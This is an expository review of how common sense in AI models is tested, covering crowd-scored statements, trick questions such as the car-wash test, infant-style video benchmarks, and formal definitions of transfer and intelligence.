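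Nguyen and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) asked 35 language models the same two questions. A model's *consensus* score is the share of statements on which its own opinion matches the human majority, and its *awareness* score is the share on which it correctly predicts that majority. The overall score, which they call commonsensicality, is the square root of consensus times awareness. This method requires no answer key, and a model can be compared with each person separately on the 50 statements that person rated.

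Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, an openly available model, beat 64.5% of the people, while Claude 3 Opus, one of the most capable models of early 2024, beat only about a third. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model by current standards, did about as well as GPT-4. Within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 8.6 percentage points. Scores had no significant correlation with how much users liked a model's answers on the comparison site LMArena.

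Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model as a whole population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, they took this to mean 90% of an imaginary public would say yes. They then compared how commonsensical each statement was to the imaginary public and to the human raters. The highest correlation for any model was 0.43. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60, but some of the disagreement between the halves must be chance, because each statement had about 23 raters, which left only 11 or 12 in each half.

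These results are a good reason to distrust answer keys, but they are weaker evidence that models lack common sense. A model that rejects the saying about showing up loses marks, although many sensible people reject it too. The majority is also unreliable here, because if the public were evenly split, 21 raters would still divide at least as unevenly as 12 to 9 about two times in three. Many of the statements are also proverbs or opinions, unlike the practical knowledge that plugs go into sockets. People agreed more about plain facts and the physical world, and nearly all the models scored markedly better when Nguyen and colleagues counted only statements of those kinds. The disagreement matters most for tests like Social IQA, where what Robin will want to do next may depend on where Robin grew up.

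### Whether the scores predict anything else

Even a sound answer key would not establish the criterion validity of these benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans tested it in 2026 on 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from six families. The models ranged from one billion to 72 billion *parameters*, or adjustable connection strengths. They ran each model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA, and on a repaired version of each benchmark. GoldenSwag and a filtered Social IQA leave out bad items, while WinoWhat and a new version of Physical IQA reword the original items.

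The models then did eight tasks closer to how people ordinarily use language. Three were about what people feel or think: judging emotions and attitudes, recognizing types of sarcasm, and following characters with mistaken beliefs. Three were about what speakers mean but don't say: implications, background assumptions and indirect requests. The last two were about time in conversations and whether a sequence of physical events is possible.

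Three of the four repaired tests ranked the models much as the originals had, and none of the four was reliably better at predicting performance on the other tasks. The fourth, WinoWhat, changed the ranking but was a worse predictor. Its correlation with the mistaken-belief stories was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original WinoGrande. Rewording may have removed shortcuts that WinoGrande shared with the stories, or it may have made the items noisier. The correlations are consistent with both explanations.

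Scores on the common-sense tests correlated positively with performance mainly on the mistaken-belief stories, the physical sequences and, less consistently, sarcasm. For implications, several correlations were negative, so models that did better on those benchmarks tended to do worse on the task. Benchmark scores would give limited help to a developer choosing a model. In a ranking of 23 models, a model's position on a benchmark differed from its position on a task by about six places on average, compared with nearly eight if the rankings were shuffled at random.

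Even the positive correlations could reflect only general ability. To check, Gevers and Daelemans worked out how much of each ranking they could predict from a model's size, family and scores on three tests of grammar, mathematics and science. They then correlated the parts of the rankings that they could not predict this way. After they corrected for the large number of comparisons, no correlation was statistically significant.

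This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it sounds. The 23 models come from six families, so controlling for family leaves comparisons among about four models at a time, and size and general ability account for much of the remaining difference. A real connection could easily fail to reach statistical significance, and some estimates were still large, especially between HellaSwag and the physical sequences. Several tasks were also very short. On the 60 items about time, a model whose true success rate is 70% will often score six percentage points higher or lower by luck, which hides real connections.

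Gevers and Daelemans also found evidence in favour of the benchmarks. They fitted a formula to five of the six families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth, repeating this for each family. They measured the predictions by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score, and negative for worse ones. For accuracy on the mistaken-belief stories, a formula using only size and general ability gave an *R*² of −0.28, and adding the common-sense scores raised this to 0.48. For the physical sequences, adding them raised *R*² from 0.04 to 0.45. The gain for background assumptions was smaller, and for emotions and sarcasm no version of the formula predicted anything.

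The benchmarks therefore seem to provide some information about performance on a few similar tasks. In both of the well-predicted tasks, the model picks the option that fits a described situation, roughly as in HellaSwag. None of the 23 models was a frontier model, and the newest dated from 2024. Correlations might be even weaker among frontier models, because their scores are so close together near the top of the old benchmarks.

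### Trick questions

Newer tests are meant to separate strong models again by asking questions that invite the wrong answer. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions on space and time, social situations and misleading wording. The test's own page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, gives a human baseline of 83.7% and a score of 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at launch. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4%. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led with 81.9%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Tabbit's more recent summary of the leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, both above the human baseline.

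The page's title is therefore out of date, but the human baseline is too imprecise to show whether humans or models are ahead. It comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all nine were equally good, 225 answers would leave a margin of error of about five points either way, and differences in ability between people could make it wider. A three-point lead is well within that margin.

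In February 2026 a much shorter test spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, a forum post about a trial by the company Opper AI, felix089 put the question to 53 models, and 11 answered correctly. When each model had ten attempts, only five were consistently right, and GPT-5 was right seven times. In a later Opper AI poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models still recommended walking and 12 recommended driving.

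These models probably know that a car wash needs a car. Their difficulty seems closer to the problem Yehoshua Bar-Hillel raised in 1958, of selecting the relevant fact from everything a machine knows. Experiments with prompts, the instructions a model gets with a question, also suggest this. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times under each of several conditions. The model never answered correctly when given the question alone. It was right 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn, but only 30% of the time when instead given details such as the make of the car and where it was parked. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 100 right answers out of 100 with the four-part instruction alone, but was right only 0%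 to 30% of the time when the instruction was placed inside longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a benchmark of 1,145 questions with a similar trap. Each question describes a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under the sea, and includes numbers that tempt a model to do a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, but it spotted the problem and refused to go along with the plan only 54.8% of the time. Eight of the models did so less than 30% of the time. These rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it had passed.

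Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't apply it. They took cases in which a model had noticed the trap and complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. The four models they tested gave a sound answer over 90% of the time. But a model that has noticed the trap already has the knowledge. It is less clear whether a model has the knowledge when it never mentions the trap, which happened in 29% to 60% of answers depending on the model, and Wu and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on those answers.

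A test made up entirely of traps has another flaw. A model that always suspects a trap, or always says "drive", gets full marks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 questions in two versions, much as Levesque had done with pronouns. In one pair, the thing to be moved is a couch in the first version and a lamp in the second, and only the couch rules out the easy option. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each. A model's *selectivity* is

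*S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R)

where *p*(A) is how often it chooses the more demanding action when the hidden constraint applies, and *p*(R) is how often it chooses that action when a small edit has removed the constraint. A model that always says "drive" gets 1 − 1 = 0.

| | Demanding action chosen, constraint applies | Demanding action chosen, constraint removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
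| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models tested in the first column, but fourth on selectivity. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.88, matched the human raters' selectivity of 0.87, and the human score is inflated because the raters' own judgements determined which questions were kept. Prompts that seem to fix the car-wash problem helped little here. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations gave a small but statistically reliable improvement.

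For seven open-weight models, they also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking. A model that took into account that the car has to be at the car wash would prefer driving at every distance. In all seven, the preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, following a curve nearly the same as the one for a trip to a coffee shop, but lower. Six of them recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, consistently recommended driving, but mainly because its preference for walking was weaker to begin with, even for a coffee shop 10 metres away.

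Models still had the original weakness in July 2026, when Li and colleagues tested ten of them on the paired questions. The models chose correctly 73% of the time when the hidden constraint was that an object had to be at the destination, and at least 92% of the time for every other type of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said to drive 46% of the time. The ten did not include the models that now lead SimpleBench.

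## Tests of physical common sense in images and video

The Physical IQA questions, like the car wash ones, describe a situation in words. But people know a good deal about objects before they can talk. Video tests check whether machines have this kind of knowledge, and several use methods from research on infants.

### What infants expect

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others proposed that people have *core knowledge*, systems for thinking about objects, agents, number and space that are inborn or develop early. For example, people might expect that someone who reached for a toy will reach for it again if it moves (agents), or that one doll and another make two (number). The video tests mostly concern objects, particularly the expectations that they continue to exist when hidden (*permanence*), keep their shape and other properties (*immutability*), move along unbroken paths (*continuity*)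 and don't pass through each other (*solidity*).

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In the *violation-of-expectation* method, an infant sees two similar events, one of which is impossible. If infants look longer at the impossible event, researchers infer that it surprised them because they expected something else.

Critics suggest that infants may look longer at one event simply because they prefer its appearance. Suppose a screen drops to show a ball in one event and a bare floor in the other. A baby might stare at the floor because the ball should be there, or because she likes the floor's pattern. To reduce this problem, researchers first show infants similar events until they lose interest. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, say that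 this helps "to some degree". But it can also create a new problem, because a bored infant may look longer at whichever event is less like the ones she has just seen.

Total looking time is also a crude measure. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study that detected infants' sensitivity to odd events from where they looked, when total looking time had missed it.

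### Prediction error in place of looking time

The American defence research agency DARPA helped to bring these methods into AI. Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018) reported the agency's plans for a programme called Machine Common Sense. DARPA (2022) described one aim as building computer models of what children know about objects, agents and places. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022) explain how the programme's evaluation team based its tests of the systems on experiments on infants.

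For a video model, the usual substitute for looking time is prediction error. Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a model from Meta that consists of two neural networks. The first, the encoder, turns video into a list of numbers that represents its content. The second predicts the numbers for a part of the video that the developers have hidden. V-JEPA learned from ordinary videos, and nobody told it which events were possible. In the test, it receives the opening of a clip and predicts the numbers for what comes next. A program then works out the average error

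*E* = (1/*n*) × (|*p*₁ − *z*₁| + |*p*₂ − *z*₂| + … + |*p*ₙ − *z*ₙ|)

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the predicted numbers and *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the ones the encoder produces from the actual footage. Researchers call *E* the model's surprise. The model passes a pair of clips if *E* is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, then comes out on the other side in the possible clip but never does in the impossible one. Suppose the program divides each clip into ten short stretches, and the error is 0.40 in every stretch except the one where the ball should come out. If the model predicts a ball there, the error might stay at 0.40 in the possible clip and rise to 0.60 in the impossible one. The impossible clip then has the higher average error, 0.42 compared with 0.40, and the model passes. If the model has lost track of the ball and predicts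 an empty floor, the error rises in the possible clip instead, and the model fails. The clips have to come in matched pairs because a busy street is harder to predict than a bare room, whether or not anything impossible happens.

V-JEPA passed 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. In two other sets, it passed 66% (GRASP) and 62% (InfLevel-lab). A model that predicts pixels and two that answer in words, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video beat chance on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine doesn't need built-in core knowledge to acquire an intuitive grasp of physics. They may well be right about machines, but their results don't show whether infants are born with such knowledge.

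The 66% and 62% are less reliable than the 98%. For each physical property, Garrido and colleagues used whatever length of opening footage gave a model its best score. *Time-JEPA* (2026) kept the settings fixed and got 50.7% for an original V-JEPA on GRASP, although a difference in model size may explain part of the gap. Some of the pairs also contain simple visual cues that give away the answer. Untrained networks averaged 58% on GRASP's items about whether an object has support.

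### IntPhys 2

V-JEPA scored nearly perfectly on IntPhys, so Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder version, *IntPhys 2*, with 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos. Objects stay out of view for longer, sometimes because the camera turns away.

Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with a brick in its way in two videos and no brick in the other two. In each pair, the ball changes course in one video and goes straight on in the other. It should change course only if it hits the brick, so each ending is possible in one pair and impossible in the other. A model that finds changes of course harder to predict will pass one pair and fail the other. Psychologists can use the same design to rule out an infant's preference for one ending.

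For the human baseline, participants first watched ten videos in which nothing impossible happened. Three people then rated each test video from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible), and the majority decided the answer. The table gives the percentage correct on the older test and on the part of IntPhys 2 whose answers Bordes and colleagues keep secret.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 (secret answers) |
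|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 56.1 |
| Human raters | – | 92.4 |

People and models were tested under different conditions. People and Gemini judged one video at a time, while the two V-JEPA models had the easier task of comparing a matched pair. Gemini also received only one frame per second by default and no practice videos. V-JEPA 2's 56.4% is 97 correct pairs out of 172, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

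The cause of the low scores is less clear. Bordes and colleagues suspect poor short-term memory, because the objects stay hidden for so long. A model that doesn't retain information about a hidden ball will fail an item about permanence even if it has learned that hidden objects still exist.

### Whether prediction error measures surprise

Like looking time, prediction error can rise for reasons unrelated to physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* with a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case, the ball either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling. Stopping on the platform and falling through the gap are normal, while the other two outcomes are physically impossible.

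V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping, both with the gap and with the platform. This pattern looked like correct physical understanding in the gap setting but not in the platform setting. The simplest explanation is that stopping was harder for the model to predict. A test with gaps alone would have suggested that the model had learned that unsupported objects fall. In other clips, changing the colours throughout lowered the error, and replacing the clip with a single frozen frame raised it.

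The same doubt applies to looser tests. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its model's error rose when objects jumped to a random place, and offers this as a sign of physical understanding. Hristov and colleagues found that a change of colour also raised that model's error.

Xu and Cai checked where in the picture the error arises by marking the patches of each video in which the impossible event becomes visible and comparing the error there with the error over the whole picture. For a small V-JEPA model trained on footage from cameras worn on infants' heads, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model passed when scored on the whole picture but failed when scored on the marked patches.

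This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was only partly trained and got fewer than half the pairs right on either measure, and two near-random measures will often disagree. A similar model provides stronger evidence. It passed about 80% of the continuity pairs when scored on the whole picture but only 54% when scored on the relevant patches. Much of its success on those pairs seems to have come from parts of the picture other than the impossible event.

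### Judging the videos that models generate

Other tests require a model to generate a video of what happens next. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a set of 66 real experiments on solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of dominoes interrupts their fall. A model gets up to three seconds of video, or just its last frame, usually with a description, and generates the next five seconds.

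A program then compares the result with what really happened. One of its four measures takes the area *R* in which something moved in the real video and the area *G* in which something moved in the generated one, and divides their overlap by their combined area:

overlap score = |*R* ∩ *G*| / |*R* ∪ *G*|

If each area covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 33%. The other measures account for when and how much things moved, and how closely the pixels match. Motamed and colleagues filmed each experiment twice and set 100 as the score one real take gets when compared with the other. Scores are therefore relative to how repeatable the event is, and there is no human baseline.

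The best of the eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was given a real video and one generated by Sora, it identified the generated one only 55.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Motamed and colleagues conclude that realism and physical understanding are unrelated, but eight models are too few to establish this. Sora also lost marks for cutting to new camera angles, which is a failure to follow instructions. Some errors were plainly physical, such as a lit candle appearing in Runway Gen 3's video when a burning match touched water.

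*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark. Of the 198 videos that models have to continue, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions and 59 contained stray movements that affected the score. After corrections and a change to the scoring, six newer models scored between 25 and 35, with xAI's Grok Imagine Video first. The ranking changed considerably. Under the original rules, the best of the six scored 35.4, compared with 22.8 for the best model given a single starting frame in the first study.

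Sora 2's results show that such a score depends heavily on things other than physical common sense. Better prompts doubled its original score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. An October 2025 run with the old prompts had scored 42.8, so the service itself seems to have got worse by April 2026.

### The newest results, and why the formats disagree

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests video generation with pairs of nearly identical pictures that have opposite outcomes, such as a box that sticks out slightly too far over the edge of a table to stay up and one that doesn't. A model can get a single video right by luck, so it solves a pair only if it gets both outcomes right. Guessing would score 25%. Two Gemini models labelled what happened in each generated video, however unrealistic it looked.

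The best of 11 video generators, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of the pairs on average, with 31.3% on real-world scenes and 5.3% on simulated ones. The models scored below chance because they usually showed the same outcome for both pictures in a pair, which guarantees a failure, not because they consistently predicted the opposite of what would happen. Only 59 of the 300 real-world pictures came from filmed events, and most of the rest were edited photographs or staged synthetic images.

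The test is most useful for comparing formats on the same pictures. The table gives the share of real-world pairs solved.

| Method | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 generates a video | 31.3% |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 generates a video after being told the outcome | 86.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon answers in words | 87.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon writes code to measure the picture, then answers | 93.3% |

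The first two rows are for one model, so they separate predicting what will happen from drawing it. Gemini Omni Flash could usually draw the right outcome but had not identified which outcome was right. The comparison is slightly generous, because only one of the two judges marked the second row. The last two rows separate seeing from reasoning. Luo and colleagues varied simulated scenes in small steps. Argon's spoken answers were right only 38% of the time on the scenes closest to the tipping point, but when it measured the picture first, they were right over 99% of the time across all the scenes. Its main difficulty on these scenes was judging small distances without measuring them.

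Each format therefore requires something besides physics. To answer in words, a model must notice the event in whatever frames it receives and understand the question. Bordes and colleagues found that rewording the question could change a model's score considerably. To generate a video, a model must render the scene and keep the camera still. Tests of generated video also differ in their standards. *SPAR* (2026) points out that some measure closeness to a real recording, others agreement with physical principles, and others whether the requested event happens at all.

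Tests based on prediction error demand the least of a model, because it never has to name or draw anything. But they reduce everything the model has represented to one number, which can lose useful information. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes classifiers trained to answer IntPhys 2 from V-JEPA 2's internal representations. A classifier that could relate different moments of a clip scored 78.4%, while one that only took a weighted sum of the values in the representations scored 41.2%. The set of test items seems to have been small, and the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so some of the performance may come from them rather than from V-JEPA 2. A high score would show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to predict what happens next.

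## How transfer is defined and measured

A claim of transfer requires comparing learners with and without some earlier experience, as Garrido and colleagues did with trained and untrained video models. How much the old and new tasks differ also matters.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call transfer *near* when the new task closely resembles the old one, for example when the kitchen guest moves from one gas hob to another. They call it *far* when the tasks look unrelated, for example when a nurse who has learned to sort patients by urgency sorts a backlog of broken bicycles the same way.

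The best-known experiments on far transfer use a medical puzzle. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour without operating. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he sends small groups down different roads at the same time.

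Of the students who had the story in front of them and were told to use it, 76% found the converging rays, compared with 8% of those without the story. In a later experiment, students memorized the story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a test of recall. Of the 12 who then read a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 solved the problem. Of the 15 who got no hint, three did, and two of those gave only part of the solution and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, so forgetting can't explain the difference.

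These groups are small, but later experiments found the same pattern. Pedone et al. (2001) summarize the typical solution rates across this experiment and its successors as about 10% with no story and 30% with a story that looked very different but no hint. Roughly another 50% solved the problem after a hint. Most people could use the analogy but didn't notice it on their own, which is a little like the language models that have the information that a car wash needs a car but still recommend walking.

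Small changes can also remove the effect. Needham and Begg (1991) describe a study in which students who had read two such stories transferred the idea unprompted, and a later one in which students didn't, after a new experimenter handed out the problem in a different ink and typeface. Reading a story can also make students less likely to suggest other solutions. In Gick and Holyoak's second experiment, 28% of the students without a story suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who had read about the general.

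Results like these led Detterman (1993) to argue that transfer is not important in explaining intelligence. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), thought the debate over transfer had lasted a century because people were comparing different things. They list nine dimensions on which cases of transfer can differ. Three concern what transfers: the skill itself, the change in performance that researchers look for, and whether the learner has to remember the skill or only carry it out. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social situation and the medium. On this scheme, the fortress story is far from the tumour problem in its field of knowledge but close in time, place and medium, since the students read both on paper in one session. Barnett and Ceci conclude that it is a mistake to look for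 a single effect size for far transfer.

### Three measures from one learning curve

Suppose two trainees learn to identify five kinds of fault in X-ray images of welds. One has worked with medical X-rays and the other hasn't. After *n* practice images, their percentages of correct answers are

experienced: 90 − 50 × 2^(−*n*/100)

inexperienced: 80 − 60 × 2^(−*n*/100)

| Practice images | Experienced | Inexperienced |
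|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 65 | 50 |
| 200 | 78 | 65 |
| 300 | 84 | 73 |
| Thousands | 90 | 80 |

These invented figures show transfer in three ways. The experienced trainee starts 20 percentage points higher. She reaches a set level, 65%, after 100 images, while the other trainee needs 200. She also finishes 10 points higher.

The three measures needn't agree. Someone with habits from a similar job might start badly and still finish ahead, or have a head start that disappears within a week. The second measure also depends on the performance level chosen. The experienced trainee needs about 32 images to reach 50%, while the other needs 100, a ratio of about three to one, but the other will never reach 85%. Most benchmarks give a model no practice, so they can only show the first measure. The tumour experiments also recorded only that measure.

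### A limit on how badly transfer can go

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, treat the problem mathematically. Their example is a spam filter that has learned from one group's email (the source) and has to work for a new user (the target). In its simplest form, their result is

*e*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *e*ₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

Here *h* is the filter, *e*ₛ(*h*) is its error rate on the source and *e*ₜ(*h*) is its error rate on the target. The distance *d* compares the two collections of email. Any two filters of the permitted kind disagree with each other at some rate on the old group's messages and at some rate on the new user's. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of filters, is ½*d*. The term λ is the sum of the source and target error rates of the best shared rule, which is the filter with the lowest such sum.

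The proof compares *h* with the best shared rule, *h*\*. On the new user's email, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most ½*d* higher than on the old email, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the formula, since λ is the sum of *h*\*'s error rates on the old and new email. If the filter is wrong on 3% of the old email, ½*d* is 6 percentage points, and *h*\* is wrong on 1% of the old email and 2% of the new, then the filter will be wrong on at most 3 + 6 + 1 + 2 = 12% of the new email.

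Transfer can therefore fail for two reasons. The new user may get quite different messages, which makes *d* large and the guarantee weak, although the filter may still work. Or the two sides may disagree about what counts as spam, even if they receive identical messages. This makes λ large, and any filter that does well on the old email must then do badly on the new, because by definition no permitted filter's two error rates can add up to less than λ. If λ is 40% and the filter errs on 3% of the old email, it must err on at least 37% of the new, and more training on the old email won't help.

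Researchers can estimate *d* without knowing which messages are spam. They train a classifier to tell the two collections apart, and the better it does, the greater the distance. They can't estimate λ that way, because it depends on the right answers for the new user. Estimating *d* from samples also adds a term to the bound,

4 × √[(2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ))/*m*]

where *m* is the number of messages from each side, *v* measures how flexible the permitted filters are, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For filters that take a weighted sum of 1,000 features, *v* is about 1,000, and a million messages from each side still leave this term at about 0.68. A guarantee that the error rate is no more than 68% plus something is not much use. With large neural networks it is far worse. The theorem is a good account of why transfer fails, but it rarely tells anyone how much to expect.

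### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) builds a definition of intelligence around what a system gets out of its knowledge and experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. As a formula,

*I* = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *G*/(*P* + *E*)]

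θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is how much the tester values reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training *C* that gets the system to that level, with each weighted by its probability *p*(*C*). *G* is the difficulty of generalizing from the training to the test. *P* is the system's prior knowledge of the task, and *E* is its experience during training.

Chollet defines the last three by the lengths of computer programs. Let *H*(*S*) be the length of the shortest program *S* that solves the task well enough, and *H*(*S* | *X*) the extra length needed by someone who already has *X*. With *R* for the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples, and *A* for the system as it was before training,

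*G* = *H*(*S* | *R*, *A*)/*H*(*S*)

*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]/*H*(*S*)

*E* is the sum of the relevant new information in each training step, again divided by *H*(*S*). Information the system has already learned doesn't count.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task. The first started with little of the solution built in (*P* = 0.1), needed some experience (*E* = 0.3) and had to generalize a lot (*G* = 0.6), so its ratio *G*/(*P* + *E*) is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The second started with half the solution built in (*P* = 0.5), which also made the generalization easier (*G* = 0.4). With the same experience, its ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, a third of the first system's.

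The same method gives a measure of how far apart two tasks are. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the shortest solutions, the difficulty of going from the first task to the second is *H*(*S*₂ | *S*₁)/*H*(*S*₂). It is close to 0 when the new solution adds little to the old one, and close to 1 when the old solution is no help. This is perhaps the cleanest definition of near and far transfer, but it describes only the tasks, not whether a solver will see the connection between them. Gick and Holyoak's students had the old solution and mostly failed to notice that it applied. For simplicity, the main formula assumes that the system starts afresh on each task, so it doesn't measure learning that builds up from one task to the next.

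Chollet says that he isn't offering the one true definition of intelligence. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of it. That seems right, since a retired judge who learns slowly but reasons well about difficult cases is still intelligent in an ordinary sense.

### Performance in every possible environment

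Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier proposed a measure with no reference to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an agent takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

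The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

Legg and Hutter's measure, unlike Chollet's, doesn't penalize built-in knowledge. If designers gave an agent the solutions to a thousand simple environments, its score would rise on Legg and Hutter's measure and fall on Chollet's. They also disagree about which tasks a measure should cover. Chollet points out that human intelligence is specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, for instance, but do badly when asked for the longest one. He concludes that the only workable reference is the range of tasks people care about.

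The weights in *Universal Intelligence* are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

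Chollet gives an example in which the simplest rule fails. A learner knows that the point −0.75 on a line is labeled "false" and the point 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true. If a new point, −0.1, is labeled "true", this rule gets it wrong, while a learner that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The example shows only that a simple rule can fail, since the simple rule would have done better if −0.1 had been labeled "false".

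No laboratory can calculate either measure, because nobody can compute *K* or *H* in general. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell which of those will ever finish running. Finding a short program gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. In Legg and Hutter's formula, this problem affects the weight of every environment, and the sum has infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the formula into a practical test is not straightforward. In Chollet's formula, the problem affects *G*, *P* and *E*, the terms that separate his measure from an ordinary test of skill. A tester can still choose θ and ω, count practice examples and repeat the training to see how often it works. Chollet's ARC puzzles follow the spirit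 of his definition by assuming little prior knowledge and giving few examples, but they don't produce a value for it.

### Whether training in mathematics helps elsewhere

A more practical approach is to train a model in one field and test it in others. Developers train models heavily on mathematics because a program can check the answers, so it matters whether the gains transfer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other fields. Models trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers, did better than those fine-tuned on written solutions.

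Such models differ in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's full worked solutions, using only those that reached correct answers. Another learned through reinforcement learning, receiving only a reward for each correct answer. The table gives percentages.

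| Test | Before | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
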